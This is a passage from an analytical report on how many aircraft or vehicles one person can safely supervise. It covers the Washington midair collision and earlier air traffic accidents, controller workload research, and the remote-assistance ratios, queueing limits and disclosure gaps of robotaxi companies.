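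A long-running shortage could still have made combined positions a habit, even on evenings with enough staff. The NTSB did not make that finding and put more weight on traffic pressure, which controllers described as having to "make it work".

### The helicopter route and the limits of looking out

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the official causes, starting with failures by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the tower. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on warnings. The report then lists the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. Further causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's workload with combined positions and lack of a process for assessing risk, and the Army's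 failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors.

A helicopter flying at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane descending normally to runway 33. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route and found that 49% had exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

The route was therefore a more basic cause than the combined positions. A second controller would have improved the chance of catching the conflict, but closing the route whenever planes were landing on runway 33 would have prevented it. Controllers had proposed moving the route after a 2013 near miss in the same area, and former members of their working group did not recall getting a formal answer.

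Visual separation also made the combined workload seem manageable. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the helicopter and the airliner at least 1½ miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically, often by making helicopters wait. Once a pilot agreed to keep visual separation, the controller could turn to something else. A former manager said the tower relied on pilots in this way "99% of the time".

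But the pilot's acceptance could be a formality. An Army instructor, who was not on the accident flight, told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before he saw it, because otherwise he might have to wait. Even an honest pilot may see another aircraft too late. According to a model that Homendy cites, when two aircraft approach each other at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact.

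The flight schedule also put pressure on the controllers. The airport accepted up to 36 arrivals an hour. In 2023 the regional radar facility asked to cut this to 32, but managers told staff that the request was "too political". Planes arrived closer together than the agreed four miles about 40% of the time. Controllers made room by sending some planes to runway 33, which is why the airliner crossed the helicopter route. The NTSB describes a gradual drift in working practices, and cites Rasmussen on how workers cope with conflicting goals.

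This was less clearly ratio creep in the strict sense. Airline take-offs and landings at the airport rose by 68% between 1991 and 2024, but air taxi and private flights fell steeply, so the total workload rose by much less. The clearer change was in the procedures, which called for fewer hours of separate staffing and no longer required a record of each decision to combine positions.

### Überlingen and Lexington

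Two earlier accidents involved a controller working alone. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner carrying children on holiday collided with a cargo jet near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigation agency BFU, records 71 deaths. Taipei Times (2004) reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for the airspace, had relaxed its two-controller minimum for quiet periods at night, and that the controller's colleague was on a break. The controller on duty gave his first instructions less than a minute before the crash. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* says it was normal practice there to have one controller at night because traffic was low.

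The two aircraft were the only ones in that sector of upper airspace, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, but RFE/RL (2004) reported that investigators found the controller overworked. Both can be true because he was also guiding a late arrival to a nearby airport on a different radio frequency, and maintenance had put the main telephone lines out of service. Like the anesthesiologist with patients in two rooms, he had few things to watch but had to attend to two of them at once.

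The investigators identified two immediate causes: the controllers noticed the conflict too late, and the Russian crew kept descending despite a climb command from their collision-avoidance system. They considered staffing a deeper cause because Skyguide's management had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide received the widest criticism and accepted that it had not run its training and safety management properly.

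At Lexington, Kentucky, on 27 August 2006, the crew of a regional jet tried to take off before dawn from a runway that was too short. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. One controller was handling both the tower and the radar, although FAA guidance called for two people. After clearing the jet for takeoff, he turned to an administrative task and didn't see that the jet was on the wrong runway.

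The NTSB attributed that accident to the crew, who had failed to check where they were. It named their off-topic conversation and the FAA's rules on crossing runways as contributing factors. It did not name the lone controller as one, though it said he had done paperwork that could have waited. A second person might have noticed the mistake, but only if they had been looking at the runway. In Washington, the assistant whose job was to watch for conflicts was taking notes.

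### Workload and errors

Research on controllers supports the idea that a busy or tired person notices trouble later. In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, which Homendy cites, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. The Washington conflict alert came 26 seconds before impact. A controller who took 14 seconds from the start of that alert to detect the problem would have had 12 seconds left to decide, speak and wait for a pilot to react.

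Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested people in a simulated radar room. After more than 90 minutes, participants took longer to detect complex problems, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude. This suggests that rules limiting the number of aircraft per controller should also limit hours.

Alarms help less than they might because most are unnecessary. Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007) analysed 607 conflict alerts at 22 American facilities and estimated that 81% to 87% of alerts were a nuisance. In airport areas, controllers did not respond to 44% of them, often because the problem had already resolved itself. When controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert sounded. In Washington, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, so he could tell little from the sound about how urgent the last alert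 was.

Errors also happen when traffic is light, as Überlingen and Lexington show, but heavy traffic can still be more dangerous. Suppose a tower is quiet for 8,000 hours and busy for 2,000, and controllers make one serious error per 1,000 quiet hours and three per 1,000 busy hours. They would make eight errors in quiet periods and six in busy ones, even though a busy hour is three times as risky.

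None of these studies compares combined with separate positions. The FAA probably has the data to do so for Washington. Tracking records show that planes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Staff also sign on to each position, and those records would show when one person held both. Researchers could compare the number of close encounters under the two arrangements in hours with similar traffic. Without matching for traffic, combining would look safer than it is, because supervisors are supposed to combine positions when little is happening. If close encounters were no more frequent with combined positions, the controllers who prefer combining because it gives them a fuller picture would have a strong case.

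### Staffing and rules since the accident

The United States has a shortage of controllers, though it didn't determine who was working in Washington that night. In 2025 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, put the national shortfall at about 3,000. At the time of the accident, the Washington tower had 28 certified controllers, of whom 25 were available to work. In January 2026 it was allowed 30 but had 25, of whom 20 were available, with several more in training, according to the NTSB.

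Before the investigation ended, the FAA cut the maximum number of arrivals from 36 an hour to 30 in February 2025 and removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts in March. The arrival limit fell by 17%, but the number of available controllers fell by 20%, so the tower gained little slack.

In January 2026 the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA, which it has no power to enforce. Three bear directly on combined positions:

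- Supervisors should have limits on how long they work without a break.
- Supervisors should have a tool for assessing risk as conditions change.
- Every tower should log when it combines another position with local control, and why.

None of the three would set a maximum number of aircraft per controller. One reasonable argument against a fixed number is that five helicopters in clear daylight may be easier to handle than two at night near a busy runway. But the collision shows the weakness of waiting for a controller to ask. The table never shows the controller with more than the five helicopters he had 13 minutes before the collision, so his own condition of two more may never have been met.

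A tower could combine a numerical threshold with judgement by requiring the supervisor to review the positions whenever one controller had ten aircraft. In Washington, that review would have come 13 minutes before the collision. A threshold of 12 aircraft would have prompted a review only 90 seconds before, leaving barely enough time for a second controller to sit down and learn where everything was.

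## Remote operators responsible for fleets of driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi automatically requests help when its software can't settle how to proceed, whereas the controller in Washington had to notice for himself that he needed help. A person in an office, perhaps on another continent, answers the taxi's request. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, reports that by March 2026 companies were selling rides without a safety driver in more than 20 cities.

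### Driving, monitoring and answering

Remote staff can do three jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes, so she can handle only one vehicle at a time. A monitor supervises several vehicles at once, and an on-call assistant waits for requests.

American companies mostly describe their remote staff as on-call assistants. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a US senator that staff at Aurora, a driverless trucking company, can offer information or advice but can't drive the trucks. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents don't continuously watch any vehicle, but answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool.

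The jobs can overlap. Tesla's staff also answer requests from a queue, but as a last resort they may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though in February 2026 it said no one had used it outside training.

The law differs from place to place on which job it requires.

| Place | What the main rule requires | Vehicles per person |
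|---|---|---|
| California | The company continuously monitors the status of each driverless test vehicle and keeps a link to a remote operator | No fixed number |
| Germany | A "technical supervisor" responds to the vehicle's signals, and can approve a manoeuvre or switch the system off | No fixed number |
| China | A remote safety officer, where a city allows one instead of a person in the car | At most three, under trial guidelines |
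| Japan | A supervisor, either aboard or at remote monitoring equipment | No fixed number |

California's testing rule comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring, but software can track a vehicle's status without anyone looking at its cameras. Germany's 2021 law allows on-call assistance. Japan's rules, in force since 2023, require equipment that lets the supervisor see and hear what is happening around the vehicle, and the supervisor must end the operation if the equipment fails. Neither Germany nor Japan prohibits one person from covering several vehicles.

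In guidelines issued in December 2023, China's transport ministry set the only workload cap in the table, at three vehicles per person. WeRide, a Chinese company, reports 40 vehicles per person, which appears to conflict with the cap. However, the guidelines are provisional and leave approval to city governments, and WeRide may count its remote assistants separately from the safety officers covered by the cap. If so, whether the cap applies to a worker depends more on job title than on the work they do.

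### What the published ratios count

Three companies have published figures from which outsiders can get a supervision ratio, but the figures measure different things.

| Company | Vehicles per person | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 | The whole fleet of 3,000, divided by about 70 agents on duty in February 2026 |
| WeRide | 40, up from 10 in 2024 | Remote assistance at the end of 2025, without saying whether parked vehicles count |
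| Pony.ai | 20 | How many vehicles one assistant can monitor |

Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade paper, traces the figure of 43 vehicles per agent to a newsletter that divided Waymo's fleet size by its number of agents.

The number of vehicles on the road per agent must be lower. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or an average of 23,800 miles an hour. If a vehicle in service covers 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,590 were out at any moment, or about 23 for each of the 70 agents. Some of the 70 also belong to a team that deals with crashes, police and towing, so fewer than 70 were free to answer ordinary requests.

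By December 2026 Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. It would need about 93 agents on duty to keep the February ratio, but it doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

In a March results call, WeRide (2026) told investors that the number of vehicles per remote operator had risen from 10 to 40. It named this as one of two main reasons why the cost of owning and running a robotaxi in China had fallen by 38%, and said that labour costs had become "marginal". In its next results call, WeRide (2026) put its Chinese fleet at about 1,000 robotaxis, which would need about 25 operators on duty at 40 vehicles each, rather than 100 at 10 each. In Saudi Arabia, Elektroniktidningen reports one operator for every three WeRide cars.

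Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant could monitor 20 vehicles, and later that it was confident of reaching 30 by the end of the year. Elektroniktidningen still reported 20 vehicles per assistant in spring 2026. The company's fleet had grown to 1,975 by the end of June, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026). Pony.ai's figures are for how many vehicles an assistant can monitor, and it might assign each assistant fewer or more in practice.

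The ratio matters to these companies because remote assistance can use up much of what a vehicle earns. By WeRide's own figures, its vehicles averaged 15 trips a day of about 5 kilometres each, at roughly 2 yuan a kilometre, or 150 yuan a day in fares. Suppose a remote assistant costs 40 yuan an hour and the service runs around the clock. At 10 vehicles per person, remote assistance costs 96 yuan per vehicle per day, or 64% of the fares. At 40 it costs 24 yuan, and at 80 it would cost 12. Moving from 10 to 40 could therefore decide whether the business survives, but moving from 40 to 80 would save only another 12 yuan. Pressure to raise the ratio should ease as it climbs, unless investors start judging companies by it. Pony.ai's Wang Haojun has encouraged that, naming fleet size and the remote assistance ratio as the keys to running driverless vehicles at scale, according to Longport, a financial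 news site.

### Load and waiting

Whether 40 vehicles is too many depends on how often they need help and for how long. The share of an operator's time that they take up is her load:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

If each vehicle sends 1.5 requests an hour and each request takes half a minute to answer, an operator overseeing 40 vehicles spends 40 × 1.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60, or 50%, of the time answering requests. With 80 vehicles, that share reaches 100%.

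A manager might think that 76 vehicles would be efficient, since the operator would still have 5% of her time free. But requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time before the operator starts on a request:

average wait = time per request × load ÷ (1 − load)

| Vehicles for one operator | Load | Average wait |
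|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Going from 40 vehicles to 60 adds one minute to the average wait, while going from 72 to 76 adds five minutes. The formula overstates the longest waits because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, but the average wait still rises faster as more vehicles are added.

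Sharing requests among several operators shortens the wait. If ten operators share 600 vehicles, each is busy 75% of the time, as in the second row, but the average wait falls from 90 seconds to about 4. About seven requests in ten find an operator free at once, and the rest wait about 12 seconds on average. Anesthesiologists lack this advantage because they can't easily hand a patient to a colleague. With sharing, a large company could safely run a higher ratio than a small one with identical vehicles.

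Fan-out, the estimate used earlier for drone fleets, leads to a similar limit. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who worked on the problem at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s, asked how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops too far (neglect time), and how long an operator needs to set it right (interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

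Each vehicle in the example runs for 39.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of help, so fan-out is 39.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1, or 80. The load reaches 100% at 80 vehicles, and the table shows what happens to the queue with far fewer.

One company, the American robotaxi operator Cruise, has published enough data to apply the formula. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then its head, said that its vehicles received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. At that rate, 25 to 50 vehicles would fully occupy one person. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, which implies a load between 30% and 80%. The lower figure would be comfortable, but 80% would be risky without a large pool of assistants.

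The formula also treats interaction time as fixed. An operator who switches from a blocked street in Phoenix to a fire engine in Austin has to work out what she is looking at each time, and she may need longer when she is tired or other vehicles are waiting. Later researchers, including Mary Cummings, added waiting time to the calculation.

### When a whole city asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

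Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that vehicles sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. So many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion.

The queueing formula fails here because it assumes that vehicles' requests are independent. The ten operators with 600 vehicles can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15. If a power cut makes a third of the vehicles send an extra request at once, the operators have only five answers a minute to spare and need 40 minutes to clear those 200 requests. Many of the vehicles will reach another unlit traffic light long before then.

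With 400 vehicles, the same ten operators would normally receive ten requests a minute. A third of the fleet would send 133 extra requests, which would take about 13 minutes to clear. So giving each operator 50% more vehicles makes the jam last three times as long.

A daily average would hide this surge almost completely. Two hundred half-minute requests take 100 of the 14,400 minutes that ten operators work in a day, so the average load would rise from 75.0% to 75.7%. Pooling operators doesn't help much, because they all get busy at the same moment. To judge whether a ratio is safe, a regulator would need to know how it performs in the worst hour of the year.

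Waymo responded by changing the software so that vehicles have information about power cuts and can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It said that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was adapting them to its present scale. This is probably the right fix if the vehicles handle such junctions well, since even a much larger staff could struggle with thousands of requests at once. But it also removes a human check because staff couldn't keep up, so whether it is justified depends on how often they had been correcting the vehicles rather than just approving their choices.

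Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks its remote staff's workload in real time. If they are stretched, it can call in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. This works like a self-imposed workload cap. It suits a busy Friday night better than a sudden power cut, because vehicles already in traffic still need help.

### What the seven companies withheld

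In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's report on the responses, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles.

The ratio of vehicles to agents is a poor measure of an agent's workload without knowing how often agents answer requests. Waymo had 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, and its fleet drove about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, that ratio could mean one answer every 6 miles if agents are busy half the time, or one every 280 miles if they are busy 1% of the time.

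The companies gave several reasons for refusing. Waymo said the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies measure these sessions differently, so the numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a regulator could define the terms. Waymo also said the raw number of requests isn't a good measure because its vehicles resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers, but it could publish the number that agents do answer.

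Markey's office gave more attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 for its American centres and 250 for the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. A tenth of a second matters when an operator is steering a car remotely, but much less when she is answering a question from a stopped car, because she needs several seconds to look and decide. At a busy time, the request may also have waited a minute before she saw it, and the published latency figures don't include that wait.

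The inquiry also found that Waymo was the only company with staff overseas, and the only one with a large share of agents who don't hold an American driving licence. Waymo requires these agents to hold a local licence and trains them in American road rules. Markey's office considers the use of these agents a serious risk, but it had no data comparing their answers with those of other agents.

Remote operators' working conditions vary by company. May Mobility's operators take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, with lunch and other breaks. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they feel tired, and its system reassigns their work. No federal standard covers these conditions, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wants Congress and regulators to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further.

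### Wrong answers

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office countered with a case in Austin, Texas, where, according to the NTSB, a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote operator and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

The companies' safeguard works best against hazards that the vehicle can detect for itself. Waymo gave the example of a vehicle that delayed following a suggested path because it detected a cyclist about to enter it. But when a vehicle requests help to determine whether a bus is showing its stop signal, it does so because its own evidence is unclear. If the person gives the wrong answer, the software has little evidence for rejecting it, so the two checks aren't independent in the cases where a second check matters most.

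The bus case doesn't show that the operator was overloaded. She may have had a poor view or misunderstood the scene, and an operator supervising one vehicle could have made the same mistake. To find out whether workload contributed, investigators would need to know how many requests were waiting and how long she looked before answering.

In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo's vehicles for illegally passing school buses, after a video of one case in Atlanta. Austin's school district reported many more cases. Waymo recalled its software that December to correct the vehicles' own behaviour, so remote operators do not explain the wider problem with school buses either.

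In an earlier case, in January 2024, a remote worker told a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco to proceed at a red light, according to press reports. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell, though the two vehicles didn't touch.

Two cases in well over 100 million miles are too few to estimate an error rate, and outsiders can't calculate one while the number of answers stays secret. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. If Waymo's agents answered one request every 50 miles, they would give 80,000 answers a week, and eight would be dangerous. At one answer every 500 miles, they would give fewer than one dangerous answer a week.

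### Does the vehicle need less help?

The companies have a good case that a rising ratio is safe. The vehicle does the driving throughout, so nobody has to react within a second to prevent a crash. If no one answers a request for help, the vehicle can wait or pull over. As the software improves, the vehicle needs help less often. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially, and WeRide says training its software on simulated driving has reduced the need for remote assistance.

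Waymo also reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers had in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but if it is even roughly right, a passenger is safer in a Waymo car whose remote agent covers 43 vehicles than with a typical human driver. The evidence that one person can safely oversee so much is stronger here than for any other job examined so far.

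Stopping can still cause harm. A car waiting in a lane can block an ambulance, which could easily have happened during the San Francisco power cut. Markey's office also points out that a vehicle might need human guidance to get out of danger.

For better software to keep a WeRide operator's load the same while her vehicles went from 10 to 40, it had to cut the time each vehicle needs from her by 75%. A 75% drop in requests might not be enough, because software tends to take over the easy ones first. Suppose that out of every 100 requests, 75 used to take 10 seconds each and 25 took a minute each. Removing all the easy ones would cut the operator's work by only a third, from 2,250 seconds to 1,500, which would justify going from 10 vehicles to 15.

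Motional gave Markey one of the few figures on progress. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. This suggests its vehicles have become much better at getting around obstacles. But these are shares of sessions, so they don't show whether the total number of sessions has fallen or what the other 94% involve.

Companies already hold most of the data that would settle the question:

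- requests that a person answers, per hour that a vehicle is in service
- the time an operator spends on each, including the time to understand the scene
- the longest waits, in ordinary weeks and in emergencies
- the share of answers that turn out to be wrong

If the ratio rose while the first two fell in proportion, and long waits did not get longer, then operators are covering more vehicles because each vehicle needs less of their work. If waits lengthened, or answers got quicker and worse, the company has given each operator more vehicles than its software justified.

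The share of wrong answers is the hardest to measure, but planted faults suit remote assistance better than almost any other job in this field. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events. It could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue and compare results between quiet and busy hours. No vehicle would act on the replies to these scenes. Waymo's present methods come close to this. It checks a sample of completed requests and scores agents on correctness as well as handling time, though agents who know they are timed may still hurry.

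The driving software's ability to reject remote advice needs a separate test. Engineers could feed the software bad answers in simulation and count how many it accepts. Waymo says it checks this behaviour with every software release. If it published separate results for physical obstacles and for questions such as whether a bus is loading children, they would show whether the safeguard covers both.

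Crash statistics can't replace these measurements. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* argues that only large driverless deployments produce enough data to judge a robotaxi's safety, and puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million miles by July 2026. That is enough to compare the vehicles with human drivers. But if wrong remote advice caused a serious crash once in 50 million miles, the whole record would contain about five such crashes, too few to tell whether they became more common as the ratio rose.

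Even a perfect log of requests would miss the times when a vehicle needed help but didn't request it. Requests can fall because the software has improved or because it more often assigns high confidence to wrong decisions. Finding the missed requests means reviewing stretches of driving in which none was sent, and a company that raises its ratio because requests have fallen has the most reason to do that review.
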